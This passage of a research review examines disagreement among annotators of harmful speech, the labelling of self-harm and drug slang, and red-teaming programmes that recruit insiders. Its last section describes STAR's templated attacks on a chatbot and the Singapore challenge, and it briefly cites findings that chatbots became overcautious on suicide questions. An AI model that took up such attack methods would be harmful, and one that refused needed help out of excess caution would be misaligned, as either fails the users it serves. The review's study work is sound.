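Insiders can agree much more than this. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues recruited six transgender and non-binary annotators, also through Queer in AI. They chose 109 tweets in which non-binary people had used slurs without apparent hostility, and made versions of each with eight different slurs. Two annotators labelled each version harmful, harmless or uncertain, first assuming that the tweet's author belonged to the group the slur names and then assuming that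 the author did not. The two annotators gave the same label 83% of the time when they assumed the author was a member (kappa 0.80) and 69.5% of the time when they assumed the author was an outsider (kappa 0.60).

The biggest difference from Chance and colleagues' study is that these annotators worked from a definition of harm with eleven criteria. Nine of the criteria, including attacking a minority and using a slur pejoratively, apply only to outsiders. This must partly explain why the annotators judged 82.4% of the posts harmful if an outsider wrote them and 15.5% if a member did. Chance and colleagues' annotators, who had no such definition, would have reported 56% of the f-word posts from an outsider and 29% from a member.

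The kappas are also higher than the usual formula allows. Two people who use three labels at similar rates will match by chance at least a third of the time. Agreement of 83% then gives a kappa of at most

(0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.75

The published 0.80 probably includes partial credit for cases where one annotator was uncertain. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 versions, about a tenth of the total, because one annotator had called them harmful and the other harmless. Removing them makes a cleaner test for software, but it leaves out the posts that most divide the community.

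### Experts on extremist posts

Expert outsiders disagree too. The scholars who labelled extremist vocabulary had high kappas, but they only had to decide whether a word was in-group language. *Beyond Dataset Creation* describes a harder task, rating mainly far-right or jihadist posts on how radical they were (six levels) and how strongly they called for action (five levels). A contractor with experience of such material first labelled the posts by fixed guidelines. The researchers knew little about how the contractor had worked, so they had two linguists relabel the French posts and many of the English ones, using more of their own judgement.

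Fleiss' kappa for the French posts was 0.50 for radicalisation and 0.43 for calls to action. For the English posts it was 0.26 and 0.13, which is no better than the agreement among Chance and colleagues' insiders. Both linguists were native French speakers, so they may have missed more in English. Kappa also overstates the disagreement, because it counts labels one level apart as a complete mismatch.

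The researchers then showed how much a model's score depends on whose labels count as correct. They trained a model on the contractor's labels for the French posts. Its answers had an F1 score of 65.7 (out of 100) against the contractor's labels, but the same answers scored 52.6 against the majority label of all three annotators. When the researchers trained the model on every annotator's label separately, it scored between 56 and 57 against each of the three sets of gold labels they tried.

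### Four causes of disagreement

An annotator may make a mistake, as the Chicago insiders did when they clicked the wrong label, and such mistakes should be found and corrected. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another and write a reason for each label. All four then judged whether the reasons were valid. A label given for an invalid reason is an error, but if different labels for the same item all have valid reasons, the annotators have interpreted it differently. For coded language, written reasons also let the other annotators check a claimed meaning, such as that a juice box stands for Jews.

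If the disagreement comes from missing context, adding annotators won't help, because they will all be guessing. The project should show them the rest of the conversation. If it can't, it can ask about each possibility separately, as both studies of reclaimed slurs did for the author's identity, or let annotators answer that they can't tell. A platform could also try to infer whether an author belongs to the group, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance.

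A third cause of disagreement is that a word's meaning has changed. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. Annotators who learned the word at different times may each be right about the usage they know, and a label that was correct when assigned can become wrong. The remedy is to record the date of every post and label, and to have current speakers label fresh samples periodically.

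The damage from stale labels is harder to estimate. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from different years. GPT-4o did best, but its F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on 2017 posts to 0.60 on 2022 posts. The researchers attribute the drop to changing language, but the share of hateful posts in their sample also fell, from about 50% to 29%, judging by the scores of a model that called every post harmless. That change alone would have lowered GPT-4o's score to about 0.63, even if it had recognised hateful posts as well as before.

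Their second test avoids this problem. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that kept the meaning the same, and GPT-4o's classification changed for 9% of them. So new words do make models less reliable, although most of these words had nothing to do with hate.

Old meanings also tend to survive. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) started with more than 20,000 candidate words and ended with 19 that have both harmless and hateful senses, such as "snowflake". A project therefore has to relabel individual uses of a word rather than move the word from one list to another. Franzese and colleagues took their candidates from published word lists and kept only those with a sense that Wiktionary marks as offensive. Their method can trace changes that outsiders have already noticed, but a project would need insiders to report the newest ones.

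Finally, people who understand a post in the same way may still disagree about whether it does harm, and more information won't settle this. One person may find a reclaimed slur friendly while another finds it painful, and both are reporting accurately. Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on such subjective items can all be valid, and that datasets should keep them instead of averaging them into one.

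Perspectivism is less convincing when disagreement comes from a lack of knowledge. Eight people who don't recognise a juice box as code haven't formed the view that it is harmless, so preserving their labels as a perspective would mistake ignorance for opinion. Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement among insiders is meaningful and not just noise, but several of their own examples, such as the lemonade post, are cases of missing context. A project should first deal with mistakes, missing context and changed meanings, then keep the disagreement that remains. It is unclear whether the conversations about personal experience in Munir and colleagues' experiment added disagreement worth keeping or just noise.

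### Ways of combining labels

The usual method of combining labels is a majority vote, in which the most common label becomes the gold label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that annotators like the Chicago insiders are rare on crowdwork platforms and will be outvoted there. Majority voting can also give the model opposite labels for much the same content, if one panel finds a phrase offensive and another doesn't.

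Some projects give more weight to reliable annotators. *Beyond Dataset Creation* tried MACE, a program that estimates the most likely label for each item and how reliable each annotator is, without knowing any correct answers. This works well against people who click at random. But MACE estimates reliability from patterns in the labels, so an insider who keeps spotting a code that everyone else misses may well look unreliable.

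A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. In one example, four people rated a reply's sarcasm from 1 to 6. Two gave it a 1, one a 2 and one a 3, so the soft label is 50% for 1, 25% for 2 and 25% for 3. Each system tries to predict these shares, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual shares. If 30% of annotators call a post harmful and the system predicts 20%, it is off by 10 points on "harmful" and 10 on "harmless", a total distance of 0.2.

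Perspective's training targets were soft labels of this kind, which record how many people objected but not who.

### One prediction per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' solution is to predict each annotator's label separately. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model converts the post into a list of numbers that represents its content. All annotators share this part.
2. A small separate layer for each annotator converts those numbers into that person's predicted label.
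3. During training, the system compares its predictions with the labels that people actually gave. Most annotators have seen only some of the posts, so it ignores the gaps.
4. For a new post, the system predicts a label for every annotator. The developer can then count them, weight them or look at how far they differ.

The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, about three to a post. A model that predicted each annotator's label and then took a majority vote scored an F1 of 59.5 against the real majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on the majority labels. The first model took only slightly longer to train than the second. Results on six emotion-labelling tasks were mixed, partly because many annotators had labelled too few posts.

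That is a serious obstacle for insiders. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, whereas Chance and colleagues' annotators labelled 100. Newer systems may need fewer labels from each annotator. The winner of Leonardelli and colleagues' competition put an annotator's earlier labels into a language model's prompt and asked how that person would label a new text. These examples greatly improved the model's predictions, while demographic information such as age and gender made hardly any difference. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per annotator.

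These results don't yet show that ten labels are enough to model an insider. The competition covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, not coded language, and every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. On the irony task, which had 506 annotators, the winning system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label.

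*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree and models each group. This performed better than majority voting or a separate model for each annotator, and took less computation than training the separate models. The approach could suit coded language, because people who know a code should tend to flag the same posts and so end up in one group, whatever their stated identity. But the method could hardly distinguish such a group from one whose members share a prejudice.

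### A chosen jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) lets a classifier's operator decide explicitly whose labels count. The operator specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men, or six Black and six white jurors. The system picks annotators with those characteristics from its training data, predicts how each would rate the post, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with other juries of the same composition and reports the median result. The composition can also depend on the post, with more women, for instance, for posts about misogyny.

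The jury system models individuals because members of a group differ. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, its predictions of a person's rating were off by 0.61 points on average. A version that used only people's groups was off by 0.81, and an ordinary classifier by 0.90. For Black annotators, the ordinary classifier was off by 1.12 and the jury system by 0.65.

A simulated jury can only include people whose labels are already in the data. If the data includes few insiders, the system has to fill the gaps using labels from annotators who seem similar. Gordon and colleagues warn that this can go too far and erase unusual perspectives. The simulated jurors also don't learn any new codes after the real people stop labelling.

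### Two insiders and eight outsiders

Suppose ten people judge a post with a coded insult. Both of the two insiders flag it, and so does one of the eight outsiders. Pooling everyone's labels gives

(2 + 1) / 10 = 30%

so a majority vote clears the post. Giving the two groups equal weight produces

½ × (2/2) + ½ × (1/8) = 56%

and the post comes down. In general, if *w* is the insiders' share of the weight, the score is

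*w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.125

which passes 50% once *w* is above about 43%.

The table shows the result each method gives for the same ten labels. The jury results are based on the assumption that the system predicts jurors from each group will vote as the real people did.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by 7 to 3 |
| Soft label | 30% harmful |
| One prediction per annotator | Insiders 2 of 2, outsiders 1 of 8 |
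| Jury with 2 insiders and 10 outsiders | 27%, harmless |
| Jury with 5 insiders and 7 outsiders | 49%, harmless |
| Jury with 6 insiders and 6 outsiders | 56%, harmful |

Gordon and colleagues' software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. In this example, a jury with two insiders would need four more insiders to reverse its decision. An operator can see from this that the result depends heavily on who is on the jury.

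Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on each insider's label. Each insider counts for four times as much as an outsider, so if one of the two had not flagged the post, the score would have dropped to 31%. Chance and colleagues' annotators disagreed often enough to make this a real risk. A project that gives insiders half the weight should therefore have more than two of them judge each post.

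### Who chooses the weight?

No statistical method can choose on its own how much weight to give insiders' labels. When labels are pooled, whoever recruited the annotators has already set that weight, perhaps without noticing. In this example, insiders get 20% of the weight just because the project hired two of them and eight other people.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill juries for a hypothetical platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original data implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary ones. These juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. The choice of jurors therefore matters in practice, but we don't know whether the moderators chose well, because nobody established whether the changed decisions were better.

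The cause of a disagreement is a better guide to combining labels than a general preference for diversity. If the outsiders missed the code, the insiders should decide what the post means, and the project can explain the meaning to the outsiders and ask them to label the post again. If everyone understood the post but they still disagree about the harm, the weight given to each group's labels determines whose interests come first. The people responsible for the moderation rule, such as a platform's policy staff or the members of a self-governing forum, should set that weight, rather than the engineer who merges the labels. They should set it before they see which posts it would remove, and publish it along with the number of decisions that would change under other weights.

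A platform that keeps every label must still decide whether a post stays up or comes down. Gordon and colleagues argue that until people everywhere agree on what counts as harassment, any classifier will have to favour some people's views over others'. A platform can send divided cases to a human reviewer, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest. They measure division by multiplying the share of predicted labels that are "harmful" by the share that are not, which gives a maximum of 0.25. On the Gab posts, this score averaged 0.17 when their system was wrong and 0.05 when it was right. The post in the example would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and go to a reviewer, who would still need a rule for deciding.

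Another possibility is to let users set their own filters. Chance and colleagues discuss a study in which a participant objected to an on-off switch for the n-word, because it would also hide the reclaimed uses that many Black users want to see. Personal filters also leave the work of avoiding abuse to the people it targets. And if a post is a coded threat, people who might act on it can still see it after its target has filtered it out.

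## For self-harm and drug slang, should clinicians or people with experience do the labelling?

A platform that leaves up a coded insult harms the target, while one that removes a harmless post harms its writer. With self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, both mistakes often harm the writer, who can die if a sign of danger is missed or lose the one place where they felt able to talk after a false alarm. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, also warn of needless involuntary psychiatric evaluations and calls to emergency contacts, which discourage people from seeking help again.

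False alarms are hard to avoid because signs of danger are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a filter catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 messages, 50 contain real signs, and the filter catches 45 of them. It also flags about 1,000 others, so about 4% of its flags are correct.

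Labels also depend on whose danger the annotator has in mind. Krishnan and colleagues distinguish between grading how harmful a text is and how much risk its author is in. Someone who describes a recent suicide attempt when thanking a forum for its support may be in great danger, even if nothing in the post is harmful. A cheerful list of dieting tips may harm many readers without raising any worries about its author. A coded drug name may appear in a seller's advertisement, which the platform wants to remove, or in a buyer's frightened question, which somebody ought to answer.

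### How the codes work

In 2016, two studies of Instagram described the main ways users disguise harmful language. Moreno and colleagues found that some self-harm hashtags were ordinary-looking names or phrases that meant something only to members. Only about a third of the relevant hashtags brought up Instagram's content warning. Chancellor and colleagues found that after Instagram restricted the tags of communities that promoted eating disorders, users respelled them, and the respellings became more elaborate over time.

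Drug sellers and buyers often use an everyday word in place of a drug's name. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues automated the search for such words. Their software hid known drug names in forum posts, used a language model to generate other words that could fill the gaps, and treated these as possible euphemisms. It then used the surrounding text to predict which drug each one stood for. The researchers checked the results against a slang list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration. Because that list came from expert outsiders, a real term that only drug users knew would have counted as an error.

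In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to in-group language by putting 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community to three open models, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Many of the questions contained jargon that hinted at an eating disorder without naming one. The researchers graded the answers for seven kinds of harm, such as helping a user to hide symptoms. They took the list of harms from *From Symptoms to Systems* by Winecoff and Klyman (2025), who had interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates.

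The researchers also repeated each question with a short invented profile of the user. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a profile. When the profile openly mentioned an eating disorder, the models' safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The models evidently reacted more to a plain statement than to jargon. They may have missed the jargon's meaning, or understood it and failed to act on it, as GPT-5.5 did with the Chinese curse "4000+".

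The grading doesn't show whether clinicians or people with experience should do the labelling. Claude graded the answers, and one clinician checked its grades on the answers to 30 of the questions. The two gave the same grade 74% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.77, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses. Claude was more lenient in 18% of cases and stricter in 7%. But the clinician saw the answers without the questions, and so could not check whether a model had understood the user.

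### Who labels now

In recent published work, clinicians do most of the labelling. In May 2026, Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. One of them, the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim, defined four levels of risk based on a standard clinical scale and labelled every post.

| Level | What the post contains | What it calls for | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
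| Indicator | A mention of suicide or self-harm, with no clear personal risk | Available resources | 127 |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a wish not to exist, with no plan | Direct engagement, safety planning and follow-up | 54 |
| Behavior | Active suicidal thoughts, with signs such as access to means | Prompt evaluation and less access to means | 123 |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Emergency care | 212 |

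Two other psychiatrists from Kim's department labelled 20 of the posts, using only the written definitions. The researchers held no calibration round, in which raters practise together and discuss their differences, to test whether the definitions were clear enough on their own. Each pair of psychiatrists differed on two or three of the 20 posts, never by more than one level. The pairs' weighted kappas were between 0.94 and 0.96.

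That agreement is excellent, but it covers very few posts and comes from three colleagues who may well judge posts in similar ways. Kim alone assigned the other 496 labels. People who post on a forum about suicide also have little reason to disguise the subject, so the result doesn't show that psychiatrists could understand posts from a community that hides it.

Krishnan and colleagues used the labels to test OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for self-harm and other harms. The service separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones with an F1 score of 0.86, but a program that called every post high-risk would have scored 0.79. The service was poor at telling the four levels apart, and put 69 of the 123 "Behavior" posts in the "Attempt" category. Its average F1 score across the levels was 0.40, compared with 0.56 for Claude Haiku 4.5 following instructions that Kim had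 written. Because Kim also wrote the definitions and the labels, Claude's higher score shows that it came closer to his judgment, but not necessarily that it was more correct.

*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) relied on one clinician, a co-author, to judge the safety of 268 chatbot replies. Three small open models wrote the replies to invented requests about food, some of which mentioned an eating disorder. Because only one clinician judged safety, the study has no agreement figure for those labels. It reports perfect agreement (a kappa of 1.00) only on whether a model had refused the request, calculated after two annotators had settled their differences. The clinician judged all 60 full refusals safe, but only 93 (44.7%) of the 208 replies that gave advice.

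A layperson could easily miss some of the problems. For example, people with eating disorders may compulsively seek permission to eat foods such as butter, and a friendly answer about moderation and portion sizes can reinforce the habit. Clinicians know to look for this. Experts whom Pucci and colleagues consulted also warned that merely sending people to official resources may not work for those who are isolated and want somebody to listen. Someone who once received such a reply in a bad moment may be a better judge than a clinician of whether it helps.

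OpenAI reported that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with its work on sensitive conversations by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't mention in its report any raters chosen for their own experience of self-harm or mental illness.

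Projects can choose clinicians carefully because their qualifications are easy to check. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots' safety for adolescents, received more than 100 applications from clinicians. The researchers interviewed 19 and hired seven after a paid trial of drafting and reviewing scenarios. Five more clinicians joined through earlier collaborations. There is no licence for understanding a community's language, but a similar trial could test whether people with experience understand it.

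### Where clinicians disagree

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people choosing between two answers at similar rates would agree at least half the time by chance, so kappa was at most 0.42 for 71% agreement and 0.54 for 77%.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement among three psychiatrists, who rated 360 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm. Unlike Kim's colleagues, the psychiatrists had a 90-minute calibration session first. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor agreement.

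Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply. One asked first whether the reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third wanted chatbots to remind users explicitly that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for how clearly they stated the chatbot's limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that question, the third gave a 2 96% of the time.

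Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those the three psychiatrists disagreed about most, although they disagreed slightly more about replies on hallucinations. Their ratings of replies about suicide differed from the group's average by about 0.6 points, which isn't much on a five-point scale, and the intraclass correlation can be low simply because the replies are similar in quality. The dispute about reminders is harder to dismiss, because more training in the same rating scale wouldn't resolve it.

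Kim and his colleagues probably agreed so much more because their task was easier. They graded posts by stated facts, such as a plan or access to means, and the collection included many posts from both ends of the scale. Jafari and colleagues asked what a chatbot should say, and psychiatrists have no comparable checklist for that. If the pattern holds elsewhere, clinicians can label risk consistently, but a project that asks two or three of them for the right reply will mostly learn what those individuals prefer.

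### What people with experience have judged

Few studies ask people with experience to do the judging. The closest is *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 180 people about a past experience of suicidality or self-harm (52 people), drug or alcohol misuse (78) or violence by a partner (50). The study excluded people who were still in the situation. Participants used a four-point scale to rate the highest risk they had faced. The researchers then turned each account into an anonymous case description and asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to rate the same risk.

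GPT-4 agreed with the participants in 80% of the suicide and self-harm cases and 83% of the substance cases, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.85. Ordinary kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so the kappas here presumably include partial credit for near misses. Claude did slightly worse.

In a second study, 111 of the participants read a model's response to their own case. 86.5% agreed with the actions it suggested, and about 70% felt understood. They were less satisfied with the case descriptions, rating their accuracy 3.16 out of 5 on average. The researchers had rewritten everyone's answers in a clinic's style and refined them with GPT-4, which removed any slang. Clinicians did not rate the cases in either study. The results therefore show that people can rate how much danger they had been in and say whether a reply would have helped, but they don't show whether these people understand coded posts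 better than clinicians do.

Experience doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a harmful reply. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Private Yet Social*, gave 26 people with eating disorders a chatbot designed to support recovery and followed their conversations for ten days. The researchers found replies that were inappropriate for people with eating disorders, such as poor reactions to users who were pleased to have lost weight, but none of the participants questioned them. Many trusted the chatbot, and an eating disorder can feel like part of a person's identity, so advice that reinforces the illness may sound supportive. However, the participants were seeking help rather than checking replies for faults, and people who have recovered might notice more.

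People can also mistake agreement for kindness. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to spot replies in which GPT-5.6 endorsed an upset user's view of events or other people. By majority vote, the crowdworkers caught only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. These were ordinary crowdworkers, so the result doesn't show how well people with experience of mental illness would do, but it does suggest that asking raters whether a reply feels supportive won't reveal whether it is safe.

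Nobody appears to have had clinicians and people with experience label the same coded posts about self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. A study could ask adults who are no longer in danger to donate old posts and explain what they had meant and how much danger they had been in. Clinicians and other former members of the same community would then label the posts. Half of the clinicians would receive explanations of the terms, as in the youth slang test described earlier, to show whether disagreements came from not knowing the terms or from judging the danger differently. Researchers would need to treat the writers' accounts with some caution, because a person with an eating disorder may not have recognised the danger at the time.

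Such a study is most needed for drug slang. The work on drug use described here tested either software that finds euphemisms or chatbot replies to plainly worded cases. A former user's contribution could also differ by country, or even by city.

### Dividing the work

People with experience seem best suited to label meaning and tone, and clinicians to label risk and response, since clinicians know which facts signal danger and what care each level of danger requires. A natural compromise is to divide the labelling this way.

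In an invented example, members of a forum use "the lighthouse" to mean self-harm and "keeper" to mean a member who checks on another every evening. "Don't wait up" means the keeper doesn't need to check. One member writes, "forty days, then back to the lighthouse last night. don't wait up, keeper."

| Who reads it | What it seems to mean | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | A trip to the coast, or perhaps a goodbye | Ignore it, or treat it as an emergency |
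| Former member alone | A relapse after forty days, with the usual ending | Send a kind message, since such posts are common |
| Clinician with the former member's explanation | Recent self-harm, with no stated wish to die | Ask about injuries and about suicidal thoughts, then follow up |

Even after a former member has explained every word, a clinician is useful because they know that recent self-harm raises the risk of suicide. Someone who has seen many such posts come to nothing may stop treating them as warnings. Clinicians also expect suicidal thoughts to be asked about directly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians each rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. Of their ratings on whether the chatbot had confirmed the risk, 53% were "high potential for harm" because it had failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or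 was currently unsafe.

Now suppose a second former member says that the ending's meaning has changed, and that since a death on the forum last month, perhaps one in 20 people who write "don't wait up" mean it as a real goodbye. The clinician needs that estimate as well as the usual meaning, so the former members should pass on every plausible reading and how common each one is. They should also see the person's earlier posts if possible, because signs of risk may be spread across several messages, as OpenAI notes in a later account of its safety work.

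The threshold from the Chicago example, *F* / (*F* + *M*), can then help decide how to respond. Suppose that missing a real goodbye (*M*) is 100 times as bad as sending an unnecessary private message (*F*). The threshold for sending a message is 1/101, or about 1%, so a 5% chance of a goodbye justifies sending one at once. If missing a goodbye is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary police visit, the threshold for calling the police is 1/11, or about 9%, so a 5% chance is too low to justify calling them.

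Clinicians can estimate the harm from a missed case, but people who have had police at the door after an ambiguous post know more about the harm from a false alarm. People with that experience should therefore help decide when the platform escalates a case, as well as explain the words.

Former members should also test the wording of the chatbot's reply. A clinician can decide that it must ask about suicidal thoughts and offer a crisis line, and former members can say whether they would have answered it or closed the window. Caution alone doesn't make a reply useful. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a study in which only 4% of chatbot replies to questions about suicide contained evidence-based prevention content. It suggests that developers' safety efforts may have made chatbots too cautious.

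A project that divides the work in this way should recruit people for their knowledge of the community's language, not just for a diagnosis. For eating disorders, it should also look beyond the stereotype of the thin, white woman. Wang and colleagues found that the models' answers to the same questions were 15 to 25 points less safe for users whose profiles gave a high body mass index than for those with a low one. People who have recovered can probably recognise advice that reinforces the illness better than those who are still ill, but their slang goes out of date after they leave the community, and reading such posts could put their recovery at risk. It seems sensible to start with a small group of recent members who explain new terms to clinicians without having to read every post themselves.

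## What have red-teaming programmes with insiders found?

Red-teamers choose what to try, so a scenario that none of them thinks of goes untested. In the invented forum of the last section, members call self-harm "the lighthouse". An outsider would have no reason to ask a chatbot about lighthouses, and if it answered with cheerful travel advice, he would mark the reply as safe. A former member would know to try the word and see what was wrong with the answer. Insiders could therefore suggest new scenarios and recognise harmful replies that outsiders would miss.

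### Matching red-teamers to the group under attack

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) measured the two contributions separately. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, recruited 313 people living in the United States. Of these, 225 attacked a proprietary chatbot and 286 judged the resulting conversations. About 200 did both, but none judged a conversation they had taken part in. The attackers produced 8,360 conversations in January 2024, averaging 16 turns and about 12 minutes each.

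Software generated the instructions for each conversation from a template. They specified which rule the red-teamer should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive the red-teamer should be, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a group to attack, defined by race, gender or both. The red-teamer then picked a topic. Members of each group made half of the attacks on that group, and other people made the rest.

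Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-step scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. The annotators normally belonged to the group under attack, but the researchers gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. The table shows how often members and outsiders judged that the chatbot had broken the rule, and how often their attacks succeeded.

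| | Members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged as breaking the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | < 0.01 |
| Judged as breaking the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attack broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attack broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Members were clearly more likely to see hate speech, but not stereotypes. (The text of *STAR* also gives a combined gap of 45% to 30%, but the paper's tables have 38% or 39% in place of the 30%.)

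Neither difference between members and outsiders was statistically significant. Judging by the p-values, members' true success rate at breaking the assigned rule could be anywhere from 9 percentage points below outsiders' to 3 points above it. For breaking any rule, it could be anywhere from 1 point below to 13 above, so a sizeable advantage for members remains possible on that measure.

The design gave members little chance to use what they knew. The template specified the rule, the target and the style of attack, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that specialists may struggle to apply their expertise under such instructions. Most Americans also know the common stereotypes about women or Black people. An exercise on a cryptolect, where an outsider wouldn't know what to type, could produce quite different results.

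### Why members saw more hate speech

In their written reasons, members objected more often than outsiders when the chatbot alluded to their group indirectly or repeated a flattering stereotype. Outsiders objected more often when it let a user's offensive remark pass, and they seemed readier to clear a reply because it contained a disclaimer. The first difference looks like members' better recognition, but the others look like different standards. Weidinger and colleagues read only a sample of the reasons and give no counts, so it is unclear how much of the nine-point gap is due to each.

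Part of the gap may also come from the instructions. STAR told its matched annotators that a group's members are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience, and asked them to judge from the group's perspective. In Munir and colleagues' experiment, people who had just talked about their own lives gave higher harm ratings. If STAR's outsiders saw no such message, some of the extra flags may come from the message rather than from members' knowledge.

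The two kinds of annotator also mostly judged different conversations. Only 17% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes had annotators of both kinds, while 59% had only members and 24% only outsiders. If the outsiders got milder conversations, they would have looked more lenient than they were. Comparing the two groups within the 17% would avoid this problem.

"Member" is a broad term here too. The groups included white people and men, so a white man who judged an attack on white men counted as a member. Nobody had to show that they knew the language used against their group.

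### An arbitrator instead of a vote

When the two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart on the scale, an arbitrator who also belonged to the group under attack read the conversation and both explanations, then gave her own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

In one case, a user complained of racism from white women, and the chatbot replied, in part, that not all white women are racist. One annotator thought the chatbot should not have discussed the subject at all. The arbitrator agreed that avoiding it would have been better, but decided that the chatbot had only acknowledged the user's experience and had not spread a stereotype. Arbitrators usually weighed the two arguments in this way rather than just picking a side. Krippendorff's alpha across all annotators was 0.50, far higher than the agreement among the annotators of reclaimed slurs in Chance and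 colleagues' study, who had no written rule to apply.

Arbitration suits coded language because a single annotator who knows a code can explain it to someone who can act on the explanation. But as in Chicago, if both annotators miss a code, there is no disagreement to settle. Two annotators can also reach opposite conclusions without triggering a review, because "probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart on the scale. Coded replies are likely to produce this kind of hesitant disagreement. A project could catch these cases by sending an arbitrator every reply whose two ratings fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint.

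### Red-teamers find what they are asked to find

Weidinger and colleagues also sorted conversations from STAR and two earlier exercises into 20 clusters by subject. The earlier exercises were Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming programme and a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where visitors tested eight models over three days. The three clusters on racism, hatred of demographic groups, and race or gender bias contain 51% of the STAR conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of those from DEF CON.

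Anthropic's red-teamers more often sought help with crimes or explicit stories, and the DEF CON visitors asked about passwords, personal data and how the models had been trained. According to Weidinger and colleagues, most red-teamers in Anthropic's programme and a similar one at Google were white, heterosexual and without disabilities. That may account for some of the difference in subject, but STAR's instructions are a simpler explanation, since they named the groups to attack, while the other two exercises gave people much more freedom.

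A company that recruits insiders and lets them try whatever they like may learn little about their communities. It would have to ask about the community while leaving insiders enough freedom in how they attack the model to use what they know. OpenAI avoided the first problem in its work with clinicians by setting the subject, which was sensitive conversations. But its published results compare one model's replies with another's and don't show how the clinicians' judgments differ from other people's.

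### Local experts in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a red-teaming event with Humane Intelligence, an organisation based in New York, and chose its red-teamers for their local knowledge. IMDA's *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that 54 experts in areas such as culture and languages took part in November 2024, and that they came from nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, more than 300 other people joined online, and participants tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a Llama 3.1 model, for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages.

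These experts spoke the languages and lived where the stereotypes circulate, but they didn't necessarily belong to the groups being stereotyped. The University of Tokyo (2024) reported that Japan's six participants came from two universities, a research centre for language models, the national AI safety institute and a deep learning association. A professor in Tokyo may know a stereotype about a minority well without having been its target.

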